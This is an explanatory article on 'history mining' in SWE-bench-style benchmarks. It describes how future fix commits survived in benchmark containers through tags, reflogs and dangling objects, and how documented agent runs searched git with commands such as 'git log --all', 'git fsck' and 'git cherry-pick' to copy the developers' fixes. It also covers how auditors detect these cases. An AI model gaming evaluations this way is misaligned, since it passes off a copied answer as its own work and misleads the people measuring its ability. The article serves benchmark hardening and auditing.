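# Coding agents that find the fix in the repository's own history on SWE-bench-style benchmarks

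## What a SWE-bench task gives the agent and what it hides

SWE-bench measures how well AI systems repair real software. Each task gives an AI agent an old version of an open-source project and a report of a bug that the project's developers have since fixed, and asks the agent to fix it. In September 2025 it became public that the supplied copies often still contained the developers' fix, and that some agents had found it using ordinary commands in git, the program most software projects use to keep their history. This practice, called *history mining*, persists. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain at the coding-tool company Cursor had a second AI agent read 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max in 2026. It flagged history mining in 9% of the runs, which used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench corrected the problem.

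A copied fix earns the same credit as one the agent worked out itself, because of how SWE-bench builds tasks and grades answers.

### From pull request to task instance

Projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site, track bugs in *issues*, public tickets where a user describes a problem and others comment. A developer with a fix submits it as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to the code. If the maintainers accept the changes, they merge them into the project.

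Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from these records. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, the small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. That left 11,407 candidates. The team ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the developers' repair, and dropped candidates in which no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped candidates that would not install and those whose tests called functions introduced by the repair, since nobody could guess the functions' names. After this filtering, 2,294 *task instances* remained.

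A task instance starts from the issue text. SWE-bench adds only comments written before the pull request's first commit, so that later discussion doesn't reveal the solution. The *base commit* is the version of the project to which the developers applied their changes, so it is the last version without the fix. SWE-bench divides those changes into two patches. Edits to files with a word like "test" in their path form the test patch, and everything else forms the *gold patch*, the developers' own fix, which the benchmark keeps as its reference solution.

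The tests come in two groups. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the fix and pass after it, so they show whether the bug is gone. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after, so they catch a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

The agent receives the issue text and the project at the base commit. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that a maintainer would have had the same information. The gold patch and the new tests stay hidden.

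OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of how much the hidden material can help an agent. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` argument. The hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers chose while discussing the pull request. Nobody could work out that wording from the issue, but an agent with access to the merged commit could read it, because a pull request normally includes both the tests and the fix.

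### How an agent works and how its patch is graded

The first systems tested on SWE-bench were models that wrote a patch in a single response, not agents. Jimenez and colleagues gave each model a prompt containing the issue and a few retrieved source files. The models could not run commands, so nothing else in the repository could affect their patches. The best of them, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

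That changed with SWE-agent, a follow-up by the same group, which let a model act step by step and scored 12.47%, according to the SWE-bench site. An agent now works inside a *container*, a sealed-off software environment with the project installed at the base commit and the libraries it needs. The *harness* (also called a scaffold) is the software that runs the model as an agent, gives it tools and sets its limits. The simplest harness in official use, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command shell, which can run other programs, including Git. The model writes a command, perhaps to search the code for a function name or to run a script that reproduces the bug. The harness executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The full record of this exchange is called the *trajectory*.

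When the agent has finished, the harness saves its edits as a patch. Grading then begins afresh from the base commit:

1. The grading software installs the project and adds the hidden tests.
2. It applies the agent's patch.
3. It runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every FAIL_TO_PASS and every PASS_TO_PASS test passes, and a missing test counts as a failure.

The share of tasks that an agent resolves is its *resolve rate*, the number on the leaderboards.

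The tests check behaviour fairly strictly. In one task, Sphinx, a documentation generator, formatted a section of its output wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model the benchmark's creators trained, edited the right function but made it act as though the setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off exposed the mistake. However, the tests cannot detect where a patch came from. The gold patch is certain to pass, barring a technical fault, because the creators used its results to decide which tests count.

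### The benchmark family

Several benchmarks now use this design, and four of them matter here.

| Benchmark | Task instances | Source | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 12 Python repositories | Automatic filters |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Subset of SWE-bench, all Python | Developers checked each task for clarity and fair tests |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 42 repositories, 9 languages | Curated by hand |
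| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 public (1,865 in all) | 11 repositories in the public set | Longer fixes, with task descriptions that people rewrote and checked |

To create Verified, OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers examining each task. The screening ruled out 68.3% of them for vague issue texts, unfair tests or other faults. The scikit-learn case above is typical of what the reviewers were looking for. According to the SWE-bench site, Multilingual is built and graded the same way as the original benchmark and extends it to languages such as Go, Java and Rust.

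A separate team at Scale AI built Pro and required every fix to change at least 10 lines (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). The average fix changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines and 1.7 files in the original benchmark, so an agent that finds the fix ready-made skips much more work. Pro has also become more prominent. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI abandoned Verified and recommended Pro instead. OpenAI later noted that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

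### Git, and where the fix sits

A git repository contains the project's current files and a hidden directory, `.git`, which stores saved versions called *commits*. According to *Branches in a Nutshell*, a chapter of Git's handbook, each commit points to a snapshot of the project's files and records an author, a message and its *parents*, the commit or commits directly before it. A commit doesn't record what came after it, so the links run only backwards in time.

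Take a project with four commits. B is the base commit, C contains the fix, and D is some later piece of work.

```
A  <---  B  <---  C  <---  D
         |                 |
        HEAD              main
                          origin/main
                          v2.1
```

The names under the letters are pointers. A *branch*, here `main`, is a pointer that moves forward each time a developer adds a commit. A *tag*, such as `v2.1`, never moves, and projects use tags to mark releases. A *remote* is another copy of the repository, usually on a server. The Git handbook compares a remote-tracking branch, such as `origin/main`, to a bookmark because it records where the server's branch was when git last contacted the server. Branches, tags and remote-tracking branches are all *refs*, which are named pointers to commits. *HEAD* marks the user's current position. It normally points to a branch,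 but here it points directly to B because whoever prepared the task checked out that commit.

Checking out B rewrites the project's files to match B, so an agent that opens the faulty source file will see the faulty code. But C and D remain in `.git`.

Whether the agent sees C and D depends on the command it runs. `git log` starts at HEAD and follows the parents, so it lists only B and A. `git log --all` also starts from every ref, so D and C appear at the top of the list. Running `git show` with the identifier of C then prints the changes that C made, which are the gold patch and usually the tests too. Deleting `main`, `origin/main` and `v2.1` would remove C and D from the list but would not by itself erase them. They would become *unreachable commits*, which no ref leads to but whose data is still stored.

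Real histories have many branches and merges, and a pull request may consist of several commits, but the drawing is nearly accurate for SWE-bench Pro. Deng and colleagues looked for pairs of consecutive commits that together capture the resolution of an issue, used the older commit as the base, and defined the gold patch as the difference between the two, excluding changes to the tests.

SWE-bench tasks include the repository's history because developers use it to trace bugs. A file's log shows when its behaviour changed. `git blame` shows which commit last touched each line, and that commit's message may explain why a strange-looking condition is there. `git bisect` runs a binary search through old commits to find the first one with the fault. A maintainer already has this history when an issue arrives, so an agent that reads it is doing normal engineering.

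C did not exist on that day, so including it changes the task. D must also be removed, because its snapshot contains the repaired code unless someone has since rewritten it, and comparing B with D could reveal the fix even without C. Both are *future commits*, which came after the base commit and lie outside its past. A *cleaned container* is one that has had its future commits removed before the agent starts. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how that research group runs the benchmark, describes the same rule. The group deletes all history later than the original issue because that history contains the human solution.

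Jimenez and colleagues had applied this principle to the issue comments, with a cut-off at the first commit of the pull request, but not to the code. For each project they published a mirror, a complete copy with its history, branches and tags, so that no later change by the project's owners could make a base commit disappear. This helped reproducibility and did no harm while models only wrote patches from a prompt.

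### Memorised fixes and readable fixes

A model may also produce the developers' fix without looking for it. The SWE-bench projects, their bug reports and their fixes are public, and companies train language models on large amounts of public code. If the fix was in the training data, the model may reproduce some of it from memory, which is called *training-time leakage*. History mining and *upstream lookup* are forms of *test-time leakage*, in which the agent reads the answer during the test. In upstream lookup, the agent finds the same fix over the network, on a code-hosting site or in a newer release of the package.

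The 2023 SWE-bench paper checked whether models relied on memorized code by comparing results on pull requests from before 2023 with results on those from 2023 onward. It found little difference for most models. Claude 2, when given the right files, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. The paper concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by generating a more recent version of the code, but with resolve rates that low, the comparison could hardly have detected much.

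Later evidence, however, suggests that models are already familiar with the projects. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) reports a test in which models had to name the file that needed changing from the issue text alone, without the repository. The best reached 76% accuracy. Some issue texts hint at the location, and a model can know the file without knowing the fix, so this is evidence of familiarity with the projects more than of memorised patches. Brand and Denain also consider it safe to assume that current models have trained on these codebases and probably on the issues themselves. Half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier.

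A model can produce the same patch by recalling the fix from training or by finding it in the git history. A search of the history appears in the trajectory as commands and their output, whereas recall may leave no trace there. Changing the container can't remove what a model has memorised, so benchmark designers can guard against recall by using new or private code. They can guard against test-time leakage by controlling what the agent can access while it works.

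Deng and colleagues drew SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks from projects under copyleft licences, expecting AI companies to keep such code out of their training data. These licences oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source on the same terms. But the original agent setup for Pro reset the project to the base commit and left its full history in the `.git` directory, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. All 731 runs that Jain audited were on Pro's public tasks.

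## Why the fix was still in the repository

SWE-bench's creators tried to hide the later commits. Their build script reset the project to the base commit, as the setup for Pro did, and then removed the repository's link to the server it came from. Removing the link deleted some of the pointers to later commits, but it left the commits themselves on disk, along with other pointers to them.

### Clone, reset, remove

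Each SWE-bench task has its own *image*, a stored file system from which the program Docker starts a container. In July 2025 Epoch AI published a post on shrinking these images, which includes the script that prepares the repository for one task from Django, a web framework. Apart from steps that set file permissions and install the package, the script consists of three git commands:

```
git clone -o origin <the project's GitHub address> /testbed
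git reset --hard <base commit>
git remote remove origin
```

The script for a task from the plotting library matplotlib has the same three. In SWE-bench's code, the comment above the last one reads, "Remove the remote so the agent won't see newer commits."

`git clone` copies the project as it stands when someone builds the image, which may be years after the bug report. The copy contains every commit reachable from a branch or tag on the server. For the Django task, this history took up 291 of the 330 MB that the script added to the image. In the example with commits A, B, C and D, cloning brings in all four, and `main`, `origin/main` and the tag `v2.1` all point to D.

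Like a checkout, `git reset --hard` restores the files of the base commit, B, but it also moves the current branch to that commit. In the earlier drawing, HEAD pointed directly to B and `main` stayed at D. Here HEAD still points to `main`, and `main` has moved to B. Plain `git log` lists the same commits in both cases.

`git remote remove` deletes the server's address from the repository's settings, along with the remote-tracking branches, including `origin/main`. It leaves tags in place because Git stores them separately from remote-tracking branches and doesn't record which server a tag came from.

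None of the three commands deletes a commit, because moving or deleting a ref leaves the stored data in place, as Gui notes in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). Git stores commits, file contents and directory listings as *objects*, each under an identifier computed from its content.

The table follows the example through the script and then through two further steps that the original script did not take.

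| After this step | Refs that lead to D | `git log` lists | `git log --all` lists | C and D on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | `main`, `origin/main`, `v2.1` | D, C, B, A | D, C, B, A | Yes |
| Reset to B | `origin/main`, `v2.1` | B, A | D, C, B, A | Yes |
| Remove the remote | `v2.1` | B, A | D, C, B, A | Yes |
| Delete the tag | None | B, A | B, A | Yes |
| Clear the reflogs and prune | None | B, A | B, A | No |

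The original build stopped at the third row. Anyone who checked the result with plain `git log` would have seen a history that ended at the base commit and might reasonably have concluded that the script worked. But `git log --all` would still have shown D and C, because they were reachable from the tag. A single later release tag is enough to expose the fix if that release contains it, and a project that fixed a bug in 2019 has usually tagged many releases since.

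About two months before the leak became public, Epoch AI warned in its post that a model could check out a future tag, or find leftover commits with `git fsck`, a command that checks the repository's stored data. Epoch AI thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time. It left the history in place because it wanted its images to match those that the original scripts produced.

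### The pytest-6202 repository

A post on the blog bayes.net describes a test of the explanation on pytest-6202, a real task in which an agent had searched the history. The task comes from a 2019 issue in pytest, a tool for running Python tests. In the task's repository, `git log --all` listed commits dated as late as September 2024, and the post traces them to release tags.

Once the remote-tracking branches are gone, the tagged releases also limit how recent the commits in `git log --all` can be. The newest commits should therefore date from around the last release before someone built the image, however old the issue is. Two images of the same task, built a year apart, could expose different amounts of history after the issue.

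The post's author then deleted the tags. This removed the later commits from `git log --all`, but it was still possible to recover one from the repository.

The fix was still there partly because of how git stores tags. A *lightweight tag* is only a ref that points to a commit. With an *annotated tag*, which many projects use for releases, the ref points to a separate object that contains a message, the tagger's name and the identifier of the tagged commit. Deleting the tag removes the ref but leaves this object.

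In the example, nothing now points to the tag object for `v2.1`, which makes it a *dangling* object. `git fsck` lists dangling objects by default, so it prints the tag's identifier. It does not list D as dangling, because the tag object still points to D. After the deletion, an agent has to run one extra command, `git fsck`, to get the tag's identifier, but it can then run `git show` on that identifier to see D, or `git log` to list D, C, B and A.

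### What the reset leaves behind

Git also records where branches used to point, so that people can undo mistakes. One such record is `ORIG_HEAD`, where commands that move HEAD "in a drastic way" save its old position, according to Git's documentation. A hard reset is one of these commands, and *Documentation*, Blain's set of proposed changes to the manual, added `ORIG_HEAD` to the description of `git reset`. After the build script's reset, `ORIG_HEAD` should hold the identifier of D, and `git log ORIG_HEAD` should list the whole history. A maintainer who checked a cleaned repository with `git log --all` would miss this pointer, because git keeps it outside the directory for ordinary refs and `--all` doesn't follow it.

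The other record is the *reflog*, a log of the commits that HEAD and each branch have pointed to. Git's documentation gives good reason to doubt the bayes.net post's assumption that the reflog in the pytest repository was empty. Git records each update to the tip of a branch in the local repository, and `HEAD@{1}` means where HEAD was one move ago. Cloning puts `main` at D and the reset moves it to B, so `HEAD@{1}` should be D. The tutorial *doing a hard reset* tells users to recover from an accidental reset by running `git reset --hard HEAD@{1}`, which works only if the reset left an entry for the old position.

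Removing the remote doesn't clear the reflogs of HEAD and `main` either. Unless something else emptied them, the build script should have left an entry for the newest commit on the main branch. Running `git reflog` in the published image for pytest-6202 would show whether that entry is there.

If the entry is there, the leak extended beyond what the tags expose. An agent could get the identifier directly from `git reflog`, without using `git fsck` or knowing about dangling objects. The entry would also lead to fixes merged after the latest release, which no release tag reaches.

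A reflog entry also affects what `git fsck` reports. By default, this checking command starts from the index (the list of files prepared for the next commit), all refs and all reflogs, and treats whatever it can reach from them as still in use. The command began to count reflogs in version 1.5.0, and according to Git's change history, most commits that users would have considered lost then disappeared from the report. Git's developers added the `--no-reflogs` option to bring them back.

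In the example, if `v2.1` was an annotated tag, the default `git fsck` therefore lists one dangling tag whether or not the reflog contains D. If `v2.1` was a lightweight tag and the reflog contains D, the command lists nothing, although C and D are both on disk. `git fsck --unreachable --no-reflogs` lists both commits in either case. So a clean default report is poor evidence either that the future commits are gone or that the reflog is empty.

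### What pruning removes

To delete the commits, someone has to run git's garbage collection, `git gc`, which removes objects that git can no longer reach. By default, it keeps those less than two weeks old. GitHub's *Scaling Git's garbage collection* (2022) explains that another process may be about to link to an object that looks unused, and that a recently written object is more likely to come back into use. The option `--prune=now` removes the waiting period, which matters for a benchmark image because the clone is usually only minutes old.

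Even with `--prune=now`, `git gc` removes only unreachable objects. According to Git's documentation, the command keeps anything that a branch, a tag, a remote-tracking branch, the index or a reflog refers to. If the reflog still contains D, deleting the tag and running `git gc --prune=now` will leave both C and D in place. Reflog entries for commits outside the current branch expire after 30 days by default, so a script that cleans the repository right after cloning it has to clear the reflogs before it prunes. The documentation doesn't list `ORIG_HEAD`, so that reference should not protect D. After pruning, it would hold the identifier of a commit that the repository no longer has.

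Removing future commits therefore means deleting the refs that lead to them, then clearing the reflogs, then pruning, and the result is worth checking afterwards. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), which tested whether a searchable index of the code helps an agent, removed the gold patch's commit and all its descendants, and ran `git gc --prune=now` because `git show` can otherwise retrieve any stored commit by its identifier. A further check still found future commits in 12 planned runs, which the setup aborted before the agent started.

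SWE-Bench Pro's public containers can retain future branches as well as tags, reflogs and stored objects, according to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). A script that deleted only the tags would leave those branches, and `git log --all` would still show the fix.

### The same leak in SWE-bench Multilingual

After the leak became public, SWE-bench's maintainers changed the build code, but the new cleaning steps did not cover every language. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) inspected the containers for SWE-bench Multilingual and found the developers' fixes still in the history. The code that built these images removed future commits only from Python repositories. For other languages, it removed the remote but left the local history intact.

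*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes the same division. For Python tasks, the code removes the remote, prunes tags, clears the reflogs and runs an aggressive garbage collection. For other tasks, it only removes the remote. The Python repositories therefore reach the last row of the table above, while the others stop at the third.

Multilingual has no Python tasks, so the cleaning did not cover any of the benchmark. The two accounts suggest that SWE-bench prepares Python and non-Python repositories in separate parts of its code, and that the maintainers had corrected only the Python part.

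The fixes were also easy to find. Zheng and colleagues note that some task descriptions contained pull request numbers, which agents could use to locate the commit with the fix. Many projects put the pull request number in the commit message when they merge a change, so searching the log for that number is often enough to find the commit. Zheng and colleagues ran eight models before and after removing the commits, and none scored higher afterwards.

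### Telling past from future

A script that removes future commits by deleting everything dated after the base commit can miss the fix. Developers often write a fix some time before the project accepts it, so its date may be earlier than the base commit's.

```
A (1 May)  <---  B (20 May)  <---  M (2 June)
    ^                                  |
    +---------  F (10 May)  <----------+
```

In this example, a developer starts from commit A and writes the fix, F, on a separate branch on 10 May. Other work continues on the main branch, which reaches commit B on 20 May. On 2 June the maintainers merge the fix, which creates the merge commit M. If the base commit is B, a filter that deletes everything after 20 May will remove M but keep F, which contains the fix. If a branch or tag still leads to F, `git log --all` will list it.

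An ancestry test handles this case correctly. The past of B is the set of commits git can reach from B by following parents, which here are B and A. F is not among them, because the fix was not yet part of the project at the time of B, so F must be removed whatever its date.

A date filter can also mark one of B's ancestors for removal. A commit's date comes from the computer where someone made it, and if that computer's clock runs fast, an old commit can have a later date than its descendants. Removing the ancestor would either break the history or require replacing B with a different commit, because Git computes each commit's identifier partly from its parents' identifiers.

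Git can apply the ancestry test with `git tag --no-merged HEAD`, which lists the tags whose commits can't be reached from the current commit, regardless of date. *SWE-Time* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate a project's history up to a cutoff, also checks ancestry when it prepares its repositories.

The test can remove more than it needs to. Many projects keep a separate branch for fixes to an old release. A commit made on that branch before B is not an ancestor of B, so the test removes it, even though a maintainer working at the time could have read it. For a benchmark, losing a little legitimate context is usually better than leaving the solution in place, since the agent keeps the full history that led to B.

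Dates are more useful to someone who reads a trajectory afterwards and sees a commit's date but not its place in the history. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, gives rules for judging whether a commit an agent opened was past or future. It ranks the commit's date first and its appearance in plain `git log` third, although it describes a commit that appears there as a guaranteed ancestor. Reversing the order would be safer, because F in the drawing counts as past by date alone, and a reviewer would clear an agent that had copied the fix.

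Checking a commit's ancestry shows whether it belongs to the past, but a past commit may still help an agent a great deal. Le and colleagues gave an agent a bug in bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous content from HTML. The bug report described the bug as a regression of an earlier issue, #56. The agent searched the log for that number, found the earlier fix and followed it almost line for line, because the new bug needed the same change. Le and colleagues count this as leakage, though they note that a developer would have done exactly the same.

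*Code Isn't Memory* also treated such cases as leaks and excluded them. Its audit of 386 trajectories found five in which the agent had opened an older commit that changed one of the files in the gold patch. Excluding these five changed every reported measure by less than one percentage point. The cleaning script could not have prevented them, because removing the older commits would have changed the task.

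## What the agents did and how it was noticed in 2025

By early September 2025, researchers at Meta had a record of Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in May, searching a repository's history for the fix. In July, Epoch AI had considered this behavior possible but unlikely.

### Issue 465

Jacob Kahn, a manager at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, made the finding public by opening issue 465, "Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation", in SWE-bench's GitHub repository. The Star's *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn* (2025), published on 10 September, dates the post to the previous week and quotes Kahn as having found "multiple loopholes with SWE-bench Verified".

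The issue cited a run by Claude 4 Sonnet on pytest-6202 and runs by Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from Alibaba, on Django tasks. In these runs, the agents searched the log and found commits made after the base commit. Kahn linked to the agents' full output so that anyone could check which commands they had typed. The issue included no estimate of how common the behaviour was.

### The pytest-6202 run

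The bug in pytest-6202 affected the headline that pytest printed above a failed test. The headline contained the test's name, followed by its input values in square brackets. The function `getmodpath` assembled this text and then replaced every `.[` with `[`, so if a test's input was `..[`, the headline showed one dot too few.

Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a test that always fails. This looks odd, but it is the right way to reproduce the bug, because the headline appears only when a test fails. The agent also searched the repository's history:

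```
git log --oneline --all | grep -i "bracket\|parametrize\|modpath" | head -10
```

The first part prints one line for each commit reachable from any ref. The second keeps the lines that contain "bracket", "parametrize" or "modpath", regardless of case, and the third limits the list to ten. In pytest, to *parametrize* a test means to run it with several inputs. "Bracket" and "parametrize" describe the bug, and "modpath" is part of the faulty function's name.

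A developer might run nearly the same search, without `--all`, to find out when someone introduced the fault. In the agent's search, `--all` added later commits to the list, including the developers' fix, which had the message "Fix incorrect result of getmodpath method".

The agent then looked at the change in this commit. It wrote that the issue described "a real bug that was already identified and fixed in later versions of pytest". It added that it needed to apply the same fix because the repository was at version 5.2.4, and then did so.

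This statement shows that the agent knew the commit was newer than the code it was fixing, but not that it thought the commit was off limits. Maintainers regularly *backport* fixes, which means applying them from a newer version of a program to an older one, and the agent described its work in much the same terms.

The run is also weak evidence that the agent needed the leak, because the bug report had already traced the fault to the line with the replacement and proposed removing it. An agent that read the report carefully could have written the same patch without opening the history.

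### The SWE-bench team's explanation

In the public discussion that followed, members of the SWE-bench team said the loophole was an ordinary bug. They said they had believed their code was enough to hide future history, but it wasn't, and that they had since fixed it and were rolling out new containers. When one commenter suggested somebody might have left the loophole open on purpose to favour certain agents, the team denied it outright. The comment in the build script about hiding newer commits supports the denial.

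Nobody reported the problem for almost two years after the benchmark came out, which is harder to explain. The team attributed the delay to a change in the models. Its members said they had read many trajectories and that only recent models seemed to exploit the loophole, in a small fraction of their runs. One member suggested that the models might have learned to do this in post-training, when a company trains an existing model further, often by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success.

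This is plausible given how companies train coding agents. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, explains that the reward for such tasks typically depends only on whether the final code passes the tests. If the training repositories also contain future commits, a run that copies the fix earns the same reward as a run that works it out, and training reinforces both. Gui takes the same view, calling the behaviour a shortcut learned in training environments that leak the answer. But neither the team's remark nor Gui's paper traces a particular model's behaviour to a particular set of training tasks.

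Agents may also have been doing this for a while before it was first reported. Reading the trajectories on SWE-bench's leaderboard meant downloading them from cloud storage, and the team acknowledged that this limited how many people looked. It was building a website for browsing and searching them, with language-model tools to look for anything resembling cheating. The small fraction came from what the team had described as a quick preliminary search, done when it had no automatic way to check existing trajectories.

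### What sets off the search

Trajectories published since then show more of what leads an agent to look for an existing fix. In one task from SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent began by trying to reproduce a bug from a 2019 issue in jq, a command-line program for processing JSON data. According to Jain, it tested the copy of jq installed in the container's operating system. The image was built after the developers fixed the bug, so the installed copy worked correctly. The agent inferred that the problem had already been solved, which prompted it to search for the solution.

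Up to that point the agent had only done what any developer would do first, although it tested the wrong program. If it had compiled jq from the repository's source code, it would have seen the bug. The clue was also outside git, so deleting the future commits would not have removed it.

More often, it seems, agents start searching when the work is going badly. Gui ran nine models on 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, three times each. The containers had no network access and no future commits, so the runs show what agents try when there is no fix to find. The models typically began with an honest attempt and turned to the history once it stalled. No model searched on two of the tasks, which left little room for getting stuck. One was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice, and the other was to add a missing file-type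 label to the description of an image format.

An agent may also guess how the benchmark was made. In one of Gui's runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a race condition in the Linux kernel's network code. It first looked for another copy of the kernel source on the disk. Then it wrote in its reasoning, "maybe the target commit exists in origin objects!" It ran `git log origin/master` and tried to list the commits on that branch that were not in the base commit's history. When this failed, it reasoned that benchmark builders often clone a repository at the base commit and may or may not leave the fix in it. It looked for unreachable commits with `git fsck`, tried the network, searched the disk for cached packages, and finally settled on a plan of its own.

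Remembering that a fix exists can also lead a model to search for its text. While working on a fault in one of FFmpeg's video decoders, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that the project had a fix and tried to download the current source file. It had no network access, so it checked the local branches and ran `git log --all --oneline`. It found nothing there either and worked out a repair from the code. In this case, training-time leakage led to an attempt at test-time leakage.

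The instructions matter too. Jain observed more attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

### How the agent finds the commit

A project like Django has tens of thousands of commits, so the agent needs search terms. The obvious choice is words from the bug report, as in the pytest run. These work because developers tend to describe a fix in the same terms as the bug.

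An agent can search a repository's history more precisely with a pull request number. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent working on a task in Windows Forms, Microsoft's toolkit for building desktop programs. In its reasoning, the agent brought up pull request 8486, which the paper describes as connected to the fix. It then ran `git log` with the option `--grep="8486"` to search commit messages for that number.

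The winforms example shows a search but no result. To prevent this kind of leak, the Qwen Team had stripped its training repositories of commits dated after the pull request. The command, as the paper prints it, also lacks `--all`, so if run from the base commit it would have missed future commits even if they had been there.

An agent that already knows which file is faulty can skip the search for a commit. Gui recorded commands including `git show origin/<branch>:<file>`, which prints the file as it stands on a later branch, and `git diff HEAD origin/<branch>`, which prints every difference between the base commit and that branch. If the branch is years ahead, the full diff is enormous and mostly unrelated to the bug, but a single file is manageable. An agent can also run `git log -S` followed by a piece of code to list the commits that changed how often that code appears, which can lead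 from a faulty line to the commit that removed it.

Agents can also look for the fix upstream, either by retrieving a pull request by number through GitHub's API or by searching GitHub for the exact wording of the issue. *The Verification Horizon* documents both methods.

### Reading and applying the fix

The list of commits usually shows the agent only an identifier and a one-line message for each commit, so it has to open a commit to see the code. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes excerpts from a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this on django-16950, a SWE-bench Verified task about default values in Django's forms.

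The agent searched the history and found a commit whose message matched the bug. It noted that a fix already existed and checked whether the current code included it. This was sensible, because if the fix was already in place, the bug had another cause. The agent concluded that the commit was "not yet in this codebase" and said this was what it needed to implement. It read the patch with `git show` and later wrote an identical one, including the developers' explanatory comments.

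The comments are the best evidence of copying. Two programmers who understand a bug may well write the same condition, especially when the fix is short, but they are unlikely to explain it in the same words. The study used GPT-5.4 to scan the transcript, and its output included this argument and cited the earlier message in which the agent had opened the commit. A matching patch alone would have been weaker evidence, because the model might have remembered the fix from training.

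Claude retyped the fix. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, took a shorter route in a run that Jain reports:

```
git show 895abd8929 -p | head -400
git cherry-pick 895abd8929
```

The first command prints the commit's changes, up to 400 lines. The second applies them to the current code and records the result as a new commit. Cherry-picking is a standard way to backport a fix. If the surrounding code has not changed too much, git makes all the edits, and the agent doesn't need to understand the bug.

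A reviewer can easily recognise a cherry-pick because the trajectory contains the commit's identifier. When an agent rewrites a fix in its own style, the reviewer has to check what the agent read beforehand. Rewriting can involve real work, for instance if the fix depends on functions that the old version lacks, but the agent still starts from a known solution.

### Where debugging turns into getting the answer

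Almost every command in these runs is one that developers use. What changes is the commit that the agent applies it to.

| Step | Documented case | When it is ordinary debugging | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | jq: the installed program already worked | Always | At most, a sign that a fix exists |
| Search the log | pytest-6202: keywords; winforms: a pull request number | When looking for the bug's origin or related past work | Usually a message and an identifier |
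| Check whether the commit is in the current code | django-16950: it was not | Always | Knowledge that the fix is missing from this version |
| Open the commit | django-16950: `git show` | When the commit belongs to the past | The fix itself, if it is a future commit |
| Apply the change | Composer 2.5: `git cherry-pick` | When backporting is the task | A patch that should pass the tests |

In most runs, then, the agent gets the answer when it opens the future commit. An honest attempt can include every step before that, and applying the patch afterwards gives the agent no new information.

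Researchers also consider the agent's purpose when they classify these runs. Gui treats browsing with `git log --all` as honest work even when it brings up future commits, because the command is routine and those commits are not its direct target. Reading later commits in order to find the fix counts as reward hacking, in the mildest of Gui's three categories. The second category covers searching git's stored objects for commits that no ref leads to, because few developers need to do that. The third covers searches of the rest of the disk. *The Verification Horizon* uses broader criteria and lists `git log`, tag lookups and reflog inspection as possible signs of history mining, which it defines as using the local history to reconstruct a future fix.

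The pytest search falls between these descriptions. A developer looking for the origin of the bug might use the same keywords, so the command alone doesn't show whether the agent wanted the origin or the fix. The agent's next steps are clearer. It opened the later commit, recognised it as later and copied the change.

`git log --all -p` prints each commit's changes along with its message, so an agent can get the fix while it is still searching. An agent that cherry-picks a commit based only on its message gets a working patch without reading any of it.

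## Which models did it and how often

Auditors have reported this behaviour in anywhere from none to nine in ten of a model's runs. The models differ, but the auditors also searched in different ways and counted different things, which can change the rate as much as switching models does.

### How auditors find a case

According to *FrogNano*, an auditor can call a run a leak only if the evidence shows that the retrieved content is newer than the base commit, concerns the same issue, and influenced the agent's patch. Auditors look for this evidence by searching the commands, having a language model read the trajectory, or reading it themselves. Most combine at least two of these methods.

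A command search takes the least effort. A script checks every trajectory for patterns such as `git log --all` or `git fsck`. The strength of the evidence depends on the command. Gui recorded agents using `git log HEAD..origin/<branch>`, which developers run to see what colleagues have added. In a benchmark task, it can only return commits from outside the base commit's past. The winforms search in *The Verification Horizon* is evidence only of intent, and `git show` with an identifier isn't evidence until someone looks up the commit.

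A pattern search also misses agents that inspect git's data in unusual ways. Some of Gui's models listed git's compressed storage files or printed `.git/packed-refs`, a text file where git stores refs.

*FrogNano*, a Microsoft paper, used deliberately broad rules to search for reward hacking in 2,499 runs of its own small model on SWE-bench Verified. The rules flagged 546 runs, and a closer review confirmed reward hacking in 31 of them (5.7%). The other 515 were false alarms, many of them ordinary debugging with git. The review did not cover the 1,953 runs that weren't flagged, so the number of cases the rules missed is unknown.

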